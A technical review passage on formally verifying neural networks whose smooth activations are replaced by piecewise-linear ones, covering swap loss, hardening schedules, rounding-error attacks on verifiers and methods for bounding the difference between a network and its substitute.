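Gradual replacement gave higher accuracy in every comparison, by 3 to 12 points. The medical test sets were small, with 300 CT images and 209 X-rays, so AlexNet's 3-point gain on CT scans is about nine images. On the X-rays, the reported spread across the five gradual runs is 12 points, compared with 2 for the abrupt runs, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that gradual replacement makes training more stable. CIFAR-10 provides the strongest evidence because its gain is the largest.

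Abrupt replacement was unusually disruptive in this study because the polynomial started with a = 0 and b = 1, which briefly turned every activation into the identity function. ReLU is much closer to GELU than to the identity function, so a gradual change probably matters less when replacing GELU with ReLU.

Baruch and colleagues also found that, even with a slow schedule, accuracy dropped at the end of the transition, when the last of the ReLU term disappeared. Dividing the final two epochs into ten smaller steps made no difference. Their best results came from adding knowledge distillation, in which the new network also learns to imitate the original's predictions. This raised the X-ray accuracy from 88.1% to 91.3%, almost level with the ReLU network. Distillation would work equally well for a smooth network and its piecewise-linear copy.

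If the blend used GELU and ReLU instead of the two functions above, its approximation error would be 0.170 · (1 − w). Unlike the error of λ-GELU, this reaches exactly zero, when w = 1, so training could then continue with a pure ReLU network and would need no final swap. *Homotopy Relaxation Training Algorithms for Infinite-Width Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) uses this kind of transition from the identity function to ReLU, but its aim is faster training.

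### Which layers should harden first

λ-GELU brings every layer to the same λ at the same time. Because errors in early layers tend to count for more, it may seem better to harden those layers first. Leonardi and Spallanzani (2020), in *Analytical aspects of non-differentiable neural networks*, worked out when this is necessary and when it is only economical.

They smooth a network by adding random noise to the parameters of each layer and averaging the result. Let vᵢ be the average size of the noise in layer i, and let Cⱼ be the largest factor by which layer j can stretch a difference. For L layers, the outputs of the smoothed and the original network differ by at most

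Σᵢ (Cᵢ · Cᵢ₊₁ · … · C_L) · vᵢ

To keep the total below ε with an equal share from every layer, the noise in layer i must satisfy

vᵢ ≤ ε / (L · Cᵢ · Cᵢ₊₁ · … · C_L)

when no C is below 1. With three layers and C = 2 throughout, the first layer may have only a quarter as much noise as the last. λ-GELU is not exactly a noise-smoothed ReLU, but the recursion for approximation errors gives it a bound of the same form. In the three-layer example, λ values of 274, 137 and 69 guarantee the same output error as 160 in every layer. The last layer could therefore stay less than half as sharp at no cost to the guarantee. The factors C depend on the weights and change during training, so Leonardi and Spallanzani suggest recalculating the schedule along the way.

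For continuous activations, such as ReLU and hard tanh, the order in which the layers' noise is reduced affects only efficiency. Leonardi and Spallanzani prove that the smoothed network approaches the original one whenever the noise in every layer shrinks to zero, regardless of which layer's noise shrinks faster.

Step functions are different. Let H(s) be 1 for s ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and take the network

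y = H(−H(x))

At x = −1, the inner H gives 0 and the outer one gives H(0) = 1. Replacing each H with a steep ramp changes this result. The ramp returns a small number λ for inputs below −λ², returns 1 for inputs above zero, and climbs in between. With λ = 0.1, the inner ramp gives 0.1 instead of 0. The outer ramp receives −0.1, which is below −0.01, so it returns 0.1. With λ = 0.01, the output is 0.01. As the ramps get sharper, the output approaches 0, although the correct answer is 1. This happens because the inner ramp's error, λ, is larger than the width of the outer ramp's rising part, λ², so the outer ramp's input falls below the rising part.

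Convergence requires the early layers to sharpen fast enough that their errors stay within the rising part of the next layer's function. For three layers with a suitable family of S-shaped curves, one working schedule sets the smoothing to λ⁴ in the first layer, λ² in the second and λ in the third.

Experiments with step functions agree with the theory. Severa, Vineyard and colleagues (2018), in *Whetstone*, had already sharpened networks layer by layer from the input side, until every neuron output only 0 or 1. Converting all neurons at once reduced accuracy substantially, while the gradual method reduced it only slightly. Spallanzani, Leonardi and Benini (2022), in *Training Quantised Neural Networks with STE Variants*, trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with weights and activations limited to three values. Accuracy depended on how the smoothing was coordinated across the layers,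 and hardly at all on its shape.

With continuous functions, Baruch and colleagues tried replacing the activations one layer at a time. They saw no significant advantage over changing all layers together, and accuracy was sometimes lower. This gives little reason to expect that an elaborate order would help much in a swap to ReLU or hard tanh. The theorems also assume fixed weights, so they don't show whether training under a given schedule will find good weights.

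### From tanh to hard tanh

No published study appears to have hardened tanh into hard tanh and measured the swap loss. The functions needed for it exist. Hard tanh can be written as

½ · (|z + 1| − |z − 1|)

and the survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) lists a version called HardTanhPlus, which replaces the absolute values with smoothed ones. A parameter ε controls how rounded the corners are. If the smoothed absolute value of u is √(u² + ε²), the approximation error stays below ε/2, so a program could harden the network by shrinking ε. This family does not contain tanh itself, however. It would suit a network trained from scratch better than one that already has tanh.

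A blend would suit both:

f(z) = (1 − w) · tanh(z) + w · hard tanh(z)

The activation's approximation error is 0.238 · (1 − w). At w = 0.9 this is 0.024, the same as for the twelve-piece approximation of tanh, and at w = 1 the network is exactly piecewise-linear. While w is below 1, neurons with inputs below −1 or above 1 still receive some gradient, though at w = 0.9 and z = 2 the slope is only 0.007.

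The closest experiment is in *Mollifying Networks* (Gulcehre, Moczulski and colleagues, 2016). They used noise to make the activations almost linear, then reduced it during training until the original sigmoid, tanh or hard sigmoid remained. The noise disappeared faster in the lower layers and when the training loss was low. An LSTM with hard sigmoids, trained to predict words in a standard collection of news text, reached a perplexity of 123.6 with this schedule and 128.4 with the hard sigmoid unchanged from the start. So gradual training can produce a better network with flat activation segments than direct training does, a benefit that the λ-GELU results do not clearly show for ReLU. But the schedule began near a straight line instead of a smooth S-curve, and the experiment measured ease of training without comparing the result to a trained smooth network.

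Flat segments on both sides could also leave neurons stuck during hardening. Severa and colleagues began with a bounded ReLU, which has the same three-segment shape as hard tanh, and some neurons stopped responding to any input as the function sharpened toward a step function. When a digit's only output neuron stopped responding, the network always misclassified that digit, and accuracy on MNIST fell by about 10 points. Giving each class four output neurons prevented the loss of whole classes. Hard tanh is a milder target than a step function because its middle segment keeps a slope of 1, but a developer who hardens tanh should still count the neurons stuck at −1 or 1.

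## Whether verifying and deploying the same network removes the gap

Replacing a network's smooth activations with piecewise-linear ones can create two gaps. The verifier's result may not hold for the deployed network, and the deployed network may be less accurate than the trained one. Deploying the verified network closes the first gap, apart from rounding, but does not restore any lost accuracy.

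Developers can choose among three arrangements:

| Verified | Deployed | Does the proof cover the deployed network? | Accuracy of the deployed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| piecewise-linear | smooth | only if someone bounds the difference between the two | same as after training |
| piecewise-linear | piecewise-linear | yes, apart from rounding | lower by the swap loss |
| smooth | smooth | yes, apart from rounding | same as after training |

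The last row looks best, but it assumes that the verifier finds a proof, and for a smooth network the answer may be "unknown".

### One score, two activations

Take a network with a single neuron and the score

a(x) − 0.85

where a is the activation and a positive score means that the network accepts the input. The property to prove is that the score stays positive for every x from 0.9 to 1.1.

With hard tanh, the lowest score is 0.05, at x = 0.9, so the property holds. With tanh, the highest score is about −0.05, at x = 1.1, where tanh is about 0.80, so the property fails at every input in the range. A developer who verifies the hard tanh version and ships the tanh version has a correct proof of a property that the shipped network lacks. The proved margin of 0.05 gives reason to doubt that the proof carries over to tanh, because the two activations differ by up to 0.238 in this range.

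Deploying the hard tanh version makes the proof apply to the deployed network, but it doesn't make that version the better classifier, because the proof doesn't establish which inputs the network should accept. The tanh version accepts inputs above 1.26 and the hard tanh version accepts inputs above 0.85, so they disagree on inputs between those values. If the boundary of 1.26 learned from the training data is correct, the hard tanh version wrongly accepts all of those inputs, including the range covered by the proof.

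Retraining could move the boundary back by multiplying the input by 0.68, since hard tanh then reaches 0.85 at about 1.26. Adjusting the bias alone is not enough, because hard tanh is flat above 1 and cannot separate 1.2 from 1.3. With the scaled input, however, the score at x = 1.1 is 0.75 − 0.85 = −0.10, and the property again fails throughout the range. No network can satisfy this property and also agree with the original tanh network.

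### For and against deploying the verified network

The main argument for deploying the piecewise-linear network is that nobody has to bound how much its output differs from another network's. For hard tanh, that bound was too loose to be useful even with three layers. Counterexamples also become more informative, because when the verifier finds an input that breaks the property, the deployed network fails on it too, and the developer can add the input to the training data.

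One run on the test set measures the combined effect on accuracy of swapping the activations and any retraining. Verifying the piecewise-linear network but deploying the smooth one avoids this measurable loss, but accepts an unknown risk that the proof is irrelevant to the deployed network. Deploying the piecewise-linear network seems clearly preferable where brief retraining brings the loss below one percentage point, as it did for the ResNet-18 of Shvetsov and colleagues.

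Without retraining, though, replacing GELU with ReLU lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points in the λ-GELU experiments. Retraining needs the original data or something close to it, and every change to the weights requires a new proof. The verifier may also run out of time before it finds one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, had attempted 60,000 robustness checks on six convolutional image classifiers before the contest, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5% overall and 14% for one network.

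Certificates that need derivatives, such as Lyapunov functions, are a further difficulty. But if the controller acts in discrete steps, an engineer can compare the Lyapunov function V before and after each step instead:

V(next state) − V(current state) < 0

This condition contains no derivative, so V can be piecewise-linear, but the machine's own equations of motion may still be smooth. The competition's LSNC-ReLU benchmark, which has a controller for a quadrotor drone moving in two dimensions, replaces those equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. A proof then shows that the controller stabilises the imitation. The benchmark's description gives no bound on the difference between the imitation and the original equations, so the first gap is now in the model of the machine instead of the controller.

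### Substitutes in the verification competition

Another benchmark, ml4acopf, at first looks like a real application in which smooth functions were replaced with piecewise-linear ones. It concerns AC optimal power flow, the problem of running an electricity grid's generators within physical limits, and it contains sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines. An exact solver for piecewise-linear networks would need all of these functions replaced with straight segments.

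But these functions only check the network's predictions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first part of the network predicts a solution from the demand on the grid, using only weighted sums and ReLU. The second part, which contains all the smooth functions, calculates how badly that solution violates the physical constraints. The proposers built this check into the network because the competition's format for stating properties did not support trigonometric functions.

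The predictor is therefore already piecewise-linear. Linearizing the sines would change the property that the verifier checks but not the predictor, so no accuracy would be lost. However, a proof would only show that the predictions satisfy an approximate version of the physics.

That could matter, because the tolerances are small. AI4OPT's documentation for its *ml4acopf benchmark* (2023) gives an example in which the power imbalance at each junction may be at most 1% of the local demand or 0.001, whichever is larger. Replacing sin θ with θ produces an error of 0.0045 at an angle of 0.3 radians, more than four times the 0.001 limit, before the equations multiply it by the line's electrical constants. Using more linear segments would shrink the error, but a careful user would still have to subtract what remains from the tolerance.

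As documented, ml4acopf has verifiers work on the smooth constraints themselves, so it is not an established example of verifying a substitute. The 2026 benchmark has nine networks and 23 specifications, which make 69 verification problems. Each specification appears about three times, which would fit one original and two simplified versions of each network, but neither the competition report nor AI4OPT's documentation describes a linearized version.

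Other benchmarks in the competition are clearer examples. A learned index, which predicts where a database stores a record, normally consists of several networks in a tree, and the first network's output determines which one runs next. Verifiers handle that switch badly, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. For a benchmark of vision transformers, the proposers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation and used only two or three layers. These choices are reasonable for comparing verifiers, but a proof about such a network does not cover the system it was based on.

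The LinearizeNN benchmark supplies the step that the others leave out. Its proposers had approximated a controller for taxiing aircraft with a set of linear models, each valid in its own region. The verifier must check that the real controller's output Y stays within a stated distance of the linear model:

AX + b + U₁ ≤ Y ≤ AX + b + U₂

Here X is the input, A and b define the linear model, and U₁ and U₂ are the allowed errors. If the check succeeds in every region, a result about the linear models also holds for the controller, provided the result accounts for these errors.

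### Exact arithmetic and rounded arithmetic

Even without a swap, rounding separates the network that a verifier analyses from the one that runs. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, treat the exact and the rounded versions as different interpretations of one network. In their illustration, a neuron adds two products:

1.75 × 0.94374… + 0.67 × 1.382723…

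The sum is about 2.57799 with exact numbers, 2.5780 with floating-point numbers, and 2.57 if the chip keeps only two decimal places. A property requiring the output to exceed 2.575 would hold in the first two cases and fail in the third. Henzinger and colleagues cite earlier work by Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, who built a network that satisfies or violates a property depending on its numerical precision. They also observed similar discrepancies in networks found in practice.

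Floating-point errors are much smaller, but an attacker can still exploit them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked small image classifiers that MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had certified as robust around particular images. They first darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong answer. Finally, they added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel and kept those that moved the scores further toward a wrong answer.

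The experiment covered 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing the convolutions, for a total of 320 cases. Of these, 82 produced an image that the verifier had ruled out, 66 for CIFAR-10 and 16 for MNIST. The fast Winograd method, which rearranges the multiplications and rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82 but only a fifth of all cases.

These failures occur very close to the boundary between classes. In the hardest case that the search solved, the correct class initially scored only 0.00032 higher than the next-highest class. The approximation error of hard tanh in a single neuron is over 700 times that margin.

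A safety margin helps only if someone has proved that it is large enough. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a network for pixel changes of 0.1 and then claiming robustness for 0.09999, because an attacker who supplies the network can scale its scores to increase the effect of rounding errors. CROWN, a looser verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones, so its looseness happened to provide a margin, but Jia and Rinard then designed a network that fooled CROWN.

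The verifier's own calculations can also go wrong. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues designed a network that triggers numerical errors in the mixed-integer solvers that some complete verifiers use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity reran that attack in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) and found that it still worked against MIPVerify and two other tools, but that verifiers that only propagate bounds through the layers detected it.

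Szász and colleagues went on to show that a verifier can be right about the ideal network while the deployed one behaves completely differently. Their attack uses the fact that the order of additions matters on a computer. In 32-bit arithmetic,

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

because the computer has no room for the 1 beside so large a number and rounds it away. In 64-bit arithmetic, or with the two large numbers added first, the result is 1. A neuron with these weights therefore detects how the network is running, and an attacker can connect it to a backdoor that changes the network's answers.

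They added such detectors to an MNIST classifier with 98.11% accuracy. One version fell to 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic but kept its accuracy in 64-bit. Another version's accuracy depended on the order of the additions, which varies with the software, the processor and the number of images processed at once. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, that version scored 0.11% with one image at a time and 98.11% with ten.

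None of the ten verifier configurations tested caught every backdoor. All ten missed the one that detects precision and the hardest of three that detect the order of additions. That last backdoor never became active in any of the eight environments tried, so missing it is a theoretical failure so far and matters less than the other results.

Szász and colleagues prove that bounds computed along one order of additions need not cover the results of another. If the deployed order is fixed and known, a verifier can follow it exactly. Otherwise it would need the order that gives the most extreme result, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard. A cruder bound from numerical analysis avoids the search. Whatever the order, adding n numbers produces a rounding error of at most about

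(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. For a neuron that adds a hundred terms with a total size of 10, this is 0.00006. For the detector above it is 4, which is larger than the 1 that triggers the backdoor. A verifier that allowed for this error would answer "unknown" where the tested tools gave a false proof. The bound assumes plain addition, however, and does not cover shortcuts such as Winograd.

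The 2026 competition dealt with part of this problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The organisers now run each counterexample through one fixed version of the software and accept it only if it violates the property with no tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this run also involves rounding, so its result may differ from the exact network's close to a boundary. The competition has no comparable check for proofs that a property holds, although the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.

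### Verifying the rounded network

One remedy is to round the network's weights before verifying it. Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Incorrect by Construction*, wrote a program that translates networks with ReLU or hard tanh into formulas for the SMT solver Z3. Exact calculations with the full 32-bit weights took up most of the solver's time, so they cut the weights to fewer bits. The developer can also deploy the rounded network, which loses some accuracy, so that the verified and deployed networks have the same weights as well as the same activation. However, the computer may still round the sums when it runs the network.

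Jia and Rinard suggest a way to remove that error too. If every activation value is a multiple of s₀, every weight is a multiple of s₁, and the bias is a multiple of s₀ · s₁, then each exact sum is also a multiple of s₀ · s₁. If the computer's error is less than half that amount, rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. With both steps equal to 1/64, the multiples are 0.00024 apart, so rounding removes any error below 0.00012. The error in the neuron with a hundred terms is within that limit.

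Many chips use whole-number arithmetic from the start. In the quantized networks that Henzinger and colleagues study, a neuron computes

s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

r = s / 2ᵏ, rounded down

y = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, r))

where every quantity is a whole number, k sets the scale and N sets the upper limit. As long as the sum fits in memory, the order of the additions no longer matters. The last line has the same three-segment shape as hard tanh, but rounding turns its sloping part into a staircase. With up to 2ᴺ flat pieces, linear programming loses its advantage, so verifiers for these networks usually reason about individual bits.

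Henzinger and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard for properties stated in terms of bits, whereas verifying an idealised ReLU network is NP-complete. Most researchers believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder. But the proof relies on numbers whose length in bits grows exponentially with the size of the problem, while quantized networks typically use 4 to 8 bits. For a fixed number of bits, a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network, so the search for one is in NP. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to verify an 8-bit network.

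In 2021, tools for verifying quantized networks handled much smaller networks than tools for idealised ones. Henzinger and colleagues narrowed the difference by computing the range of each value in advance, storing each value in as few bits as possible and removing repeated calculations. These steps made verification up to a thousand times faster than with existing tools.

Rounding also reduces accuracy. The competition includes three traffic-sign classifiers whose convolutions use only the values −1 and 1. Two of them keep some ordinary real-valued parameters and recognise 96.45% and 95.28% of German signs. The third has no such parameters and recognises 81.54%. It also uses smaller images, so coarse arithmetic may explain only part of the difference.

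Quantization also weakens the case for replacing tanh with hard tanh. A chip that reads tanh from a table with 256 entries computes a step function with at most 256 values, and hard tanh on the same chip is a step function too. Both networks have finitely many possible inputs, so a program can in principle answer any question about either, and the open problem about exponentials no longer matters. A developer who plans to quantize anyway could keep tanh, verify the table exactly as the chip stores it and avoid the accuracy loss from swapping, if the network is small enough for a bit-level verifier.

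## How to obtain a guarantee for a smooth network that stays in use

A developer who ships the smooth network keeps all of its accuracy but still needs a proof that applies to it. The developer can verify the piecewise-linear network with a safety margin that covers any difference between the two networks, or verify the smooth network directly by enclosing each activation between straight lines.

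### A proof with a margin

Let N be the smooth network, N̂ the piecewise-linear one with the same weights, and R the region of inputs in question. The property to prove is that the output of N never exceeds a limit c in R. Suppose someone has proved that

|N(x) − N̂(x)| ≤ δ for every x in R

and that a verifier then proves the stricter property

N̂(x) ≤ c − δ for every x in R

For any x in R it follows that

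N(x) ≤ N̂(x) + δ ≤ (c − δ) + δ = c

so the smooth network has the property too. The bound δ must hold at every input in the region, so the largest difference seen on a test set is not enough.

In the three-layer tanh network from the second section, knots 0.5 apart gave an output error of at most 0.17. If the smooth network's output must not exceed 0.8, the verifier has to prove that the piecewise-linear output never exceeds 0.63. Suppose it finds an input where the piecewise-linear output is 0.70. The smooth output there is between 0.53 and 0.87, and running the smooth network once gives the actual value. If that value is above 0.8, the violation is real; otherwise, the question remains open for the rest of the region. Without running the smooth network, only a piecewise-linear output above 0.97 would prove a violation.

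The method can therefore fail to prove a true property. With a complete verifier and enough time, it is certain to succeed only if the smooth output never exceeds c − 2δ, which is 0.46 here. Placing knots 0.1 apart reduces δ to 0.0067 and raises this limit to about 0.787, but each neuron then has 80 pieces. If the maximum smooth output is exactly 0.8, no number of pieces guarantees a proof.

For a classifier, the margin applies to the gap between two scores and is 2δ, or 0.34, as in the earlier argument about the swap loss. The developer has to compute the bound δ only once for a region and can then use it for every property to be checked there.

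### Asking a solver for the difference

The layer-by-layer recursion behind the figure of 0.17 ignores cancellation and uses the steepest slope everywhere. A tighter δ makes the whole method more useful, and one way to get it is to give both networks to a solver. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, describe the query. The solver looks for an input x with

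y = f(x), y′ = f′(x) and |yᵢ − y′ᵢ| ≥ ε for some output i

If there is no such input, the two networks agree to within ε throughout the region.

Most SMT solvers cannot handle exponentials, so Eleftheriadis and colleagues used hard tanh in place of tanh. Both networks in their comparisons are piecewise-linear, and their method cannot compare a tanh network with its substitute directly. A developer could instead compare each of them with a piecewise-linear copy of the tanh network. The copy with knots 0.1 apart is within 0.0067 of the tanh network. If a solver proved that the hard tanh network stays within 0.3 of this copy, the hard tanh network would be within 0.307 of the tanh network. This proof would take a lot of computation because the copy has 80 pieces per neuron. It would make sense only for a developer who then had many properties to check on the hard tanh network, which takes less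 computation to verify.

The experiments suggest that even simple comparisons are hard. The team ran the solver Z3 on a laptop with a 10-minute limit. One test compared versions of a lane-keeping network saved after 30, 35 and 40 rounds of training. The network's steering output runs from −1.04 to 1.04, and Z3 could not determine for any pair of versions whether their outputs ever differ by more than 0.5. It needed only two seconds to find an input on which they differ at all.

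In another test, the team altered a digit classifier with 7,960 parameters. Z3 proved in 30 seconds that changing one parameter moved no score by more than 10, but it timed out when two were changed. Swapping the activations leaves the parameters alone but changes the function in every neuron, so checking a swap seems unlikely to be easier. Equivalence checking of this kind is sound and complete, but practical only for very small networks.

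### Following the difference through the layers

Computing the output range of each network separately gives a loose bound on how much the two networks differ. For an input between 0 and 1, tanh returns values from 0 to 0.76 and hard tanh returns values from 0 to 1. Those two ranges allow a difference of 1, although the functions never differ by more than 0.238 on the same input. Differential verification avoids this by computing a range for the difference itself, layer by layer, alongside the ranges of the two networks.

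Let Δ be the difference between the two networks' outputs at one layer and y₂ the second network's outputs there. The inputs to the next layer's activations then differ by

(W₁ − W₂) · y₂ + W₁ · Δ + (b₁ − b₂)

where W and b are each network's weights and biases. After a swap the weights and biases are identical, so only W₁ · Δ remains. Since Δ keeps its sign, errors can cancel. If two hard tanh neurons both exceed their tanh counterparts by between 0.05 and 0.1, and feed the next neuron with weights 1 and −1, the difference there lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

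Teuber, Kern and Janzen (2025), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, built the tool VeryDiff on this principle to check that a ReLU network still behaves the same after pruning, which removes some of its weights. VeryDiff writes every value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. When one neuron's value is subtracted from another's, terms in the same unknown can then cancel exactly.

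On digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved a bound on the output difference in 352 cases, compared with 175 for the general verifier α,β-CROWN. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the counts were 150 and 121, and VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast on the problems both solved. α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples. VeryDiff refines its answer only by splitting the input region, and Teuber and colleagues do not claim that it is complete.

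The technique did not help to prove that two networks always choose the same class. The original network may favour a class by a tiny amount, and then even a small difference can reverse the order. It did help once the property covered only inputs that the original network classifies with some minimum confidence. If softmax gives the leading class a probability of at least p, with p no less than ½, that class leads every other by at least

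ln(p / (1 − p))

If the two networks' outputs differ by at most 0.17, the networks must agree whenever the smooth network's lead exceeds 0.34, which corresponds to a confidence of p ≈ 0.58.

### From polynomial substitutes to straight segments

In May 2026, Kern, Manino and colleagues extended VeryDiff, which had handled only ReLU networks, to compare a smooth network with a substitute (*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*). Their substitutes are polynomials because, like Baruch and colleagues, they work with homomorphic encryption. They fit a separate polynomial for each neuron, over the range of inputs that a verifier has proved for that neuron.

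Let a substitute neuron p receive the input x, and let its smooth counterpart σ receive x − Δ. The difference between their outputs has two parts:

p(x) − σ(x − Δ) = [p(x) − σ(x)] + [σ(x) − σ(x − Δ)]

The first bracket has absolute value at most ε, the approximation error. If Δ is positive, the second bracket lies between Δ times the smallest slope of σ on the relevant range and Δ times the largest. If Δ is negative, these two bounds swap. When the sign of Δ is unknown, the theorem uses a pair of lines that covers both cases.

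The recursion makes the same separation but discards the sign and the local slope. The three-neuron chain from the second section shows how much this loosens the bound. At x = ½, the second neuron receives 2 in the hard tanh network and 1.52 in the tanh network. The first bracket is 1 − tanh(2), or 0.036. The slope of tanh between the two inputs is at most 0.173, so the second bracket is at most 0.173 · 0.48, or 0.083. The sum is therefore at most 0.12. The true difference is 0.09, and the recursion gave a bound of 0.715.

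This argument also works if p is hard tanh or any other piecewise-linear function, as long as its largest error on the neuron's input range is known. The program currently computes ε by searching for the extreme points of polynomials. For straight segments, it would instead check the ends of each segment and the points where the curve's slope equals the segment's, which is easier. The calculation of input ranges could stay the same, because it already allows each neuron an arbitrary error of up to ε. Kern and colleagues tested only polynomials.

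The table gives their proved bounds for GELU networks. HELOC is a set of credit applications. The output ranges come from running each network on data.

| Network | Outputs on data | Polynomial degree | Proved difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, layers of 64 and 32 | −4.5 to 2.9 | 27 | 0.0000038 |
| MNIST, four layers of 256 | −18.9 to 25.0 | 119 | 0.00031 |
| MNIST, six layers of 256 | −40.3 to 16.7 | 119 | 0.046 |
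| CIFAR-10, smaller | −13.9 to 17.2 | 247 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | −14.7 to 20.3 | 247 | 18.64 |

For the four-layer MNIST network, the margin argument requires two scores to differ by only about 0.0006. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, it requires a difference of 37, which makes it useless because the outputs on real data span only 35. These bounds hold for every possible input, and bounds for only a narrow region around one image would be smaller.

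Straight segments would do worse than these polynomials. Staying within a millionth of GELU between −5 and 5 would take about 3,200 segments, each about 0.003 wide. With a realistic number of segments, every neuron has a much larger error from the start, and differential verification can only bound how much that error grows.

### Derivatives need a margin of their own

A small difference in outputs does not imply a small difference in slopes. On a segment of length h, the slope of the straight line can differ from the slope of the curve by up to

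(h/2) · max |f″|

For tanh with knots 0.5 apart, the error in the slopes is 0.19, compared with 0.024 in the values. Halving the spacing quarters the error in the values but only halves the error in the slopes.

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, had to deal with this directly. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most zero at every starting state of a machine and positive at every unsafe one. If the state changes at the rate v(x), the certificate must also satisfy

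∇B(x) · v(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

A path that starts in the safe part can then never cross the boundary. The team represented B by a network with ten neurons and the smooth activation Bent-ReLU:

z/2 + √(z²/4 + 0.0001)

This function is never more than 0.01 above ReLU, but its slope at zero is ½, while ReLU's slope jumps there from 0 to 1. Checking the condition on a ReLU copy of the certificate would therefore use nearly correct values but slopes that are wrong by up to 0.5.

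Zhao and colleagues approximated the activation and its derivative separately, each with straight segments and a proved error interval. They passed both to iSAT3, an SMT solver for nonlinear problems. The solver accounts for every value and slope the smooth certificate could have, so a proof covers the smooth certificate itself.

Errors in the slopes can still make the proof fail. Take a gradient of (1, −0.1) and a rate of change of (0, 10). Their product is −1, which looks comfortably negative. If the second component of the gradient may be off by 0.15, though, it could be as high as 0.05, and the product could be +0.5. In general, an error of up to η in each component changes the product by up to

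η · (|v₁| + … + |vₙ|)

so a machine that moves fast needs a larger margin. Zhao's team therefore also trained on the normalised product, divided by the lengths of both vectors. This pushes the angle between them well past 90 degrees, where a small error in the gradient cannot change the sign.

The training included the margins. In the first test, a car following a straight path, the networks trained without a margin on the derivative failed verification. They passed after further training with a margin of 0.01, and iSAT3 completed the proof in 8 seconds. A bicycle-balancing problem with three state variables needed a margin of 0.35 and took 22 minutes to solve. Another three-variable problem took 101 minutes, although the controller had only five hidden neurons and the certificate only ten.

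### Enclosing one tanh neuron

The second route verifies the smooth network directly. For each neuron, the verifier computes the range of inputs that can occur and finds two straight lines that enclose the activation on that range. It then propagates these lines through the layers to get a linear bound on the output, which it can maximise with little computation.

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, start from the slope. For a chosen slope m, the lowest line above the curve has the offset

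b = max (f(z) − m · z)

over the neuron's input range. The maximum is either at an end of the range or at a point where the slope of f equals m. For tanh, those points are

z = ± artanh(√(1 − m))

(The paper prints arctan by mistake.) The minimum over the same points gives the highest line below the curve.

Let z lie between −1 and 1, and choose the slope m = 0.8. The difference tanh(z) − 0.8z is 0.038 at z = −1 and −0.038 at z = 1. Its interior extremes are −0.062 at z = −0.481 and 0.062 at z = 0.481. So tanh(z) lies between 0.8z − 0.062 and 0.8z + 0.062.

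A network with two neurons shows how a verifier uses such lines. Let

y = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2)

for x between −1 and 1. The largest output is 0.30, at x = 1, and the task is to prove that y never exceeds 0.35. The second neuron has a negative weight, so the verifier needs a lower line for it. With slope 0.94, shifting gives 0.94 · (x/2) − 0.010, which is 0.47x − 0.010. Hence

y ≤ (0.8x + 0.062) − (0.47x − 0.010) = 0.33x + 0.072

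At x = 1 this is 0.40, so the verifier answers "unknown" about a true property.

With a slope of 0.47 for the first neuron, its upper line becomes 0.47x + 0.294, which is much further from the curve over most of the range. But the two terms in x cancel, which leaves y ≤ 0.304 and proves the property. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* has a similar example, in which the lines closest to the curve failed to prove a classification and looser ones succeeded. The paper also compared three tools, each with a different rule for choosing lines, on 20 networks, and no rule was best on all of them.

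### Tuning the lines

Since no fixed rule works everywhere, modern verifiers adjust the slopes of all neurons together to get the tightest bound on the output. α-CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds, does this by gradient descent, with formulas worked out for individual activations. Shifting simplifies this because every slope gives a valid line once the offset is right, so the program can change a slope at each step without proving again that the line is sound.

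GELU has no simple formula for the points where its slope equals m. For such functions, the method by Kern and colleagues encloses the curve once between two piecewise-linear functions and shifts the bounding lines against those. The verifier therefore uses piecewise-linear approximation too, but in a way that errors can only loosen the bounds, not invalidate them.

The table shows how many of 100 images each method proved robust. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. The third column counts the images for which an attack program found no counterexample, which is the most that any verifier could prove.

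| Network | Data | No counterexample found | α-CROWN | Shifted lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid, six layers of 500 | MNIST | not reported | 33 | 33 |
| tanh, six layers of 500 | MNIST | not reported | 20 | 21 |
| GELU, convolutional | MNIST | 92 | 70 | 75 |
| GELU, convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 60 | 14 | 21 |

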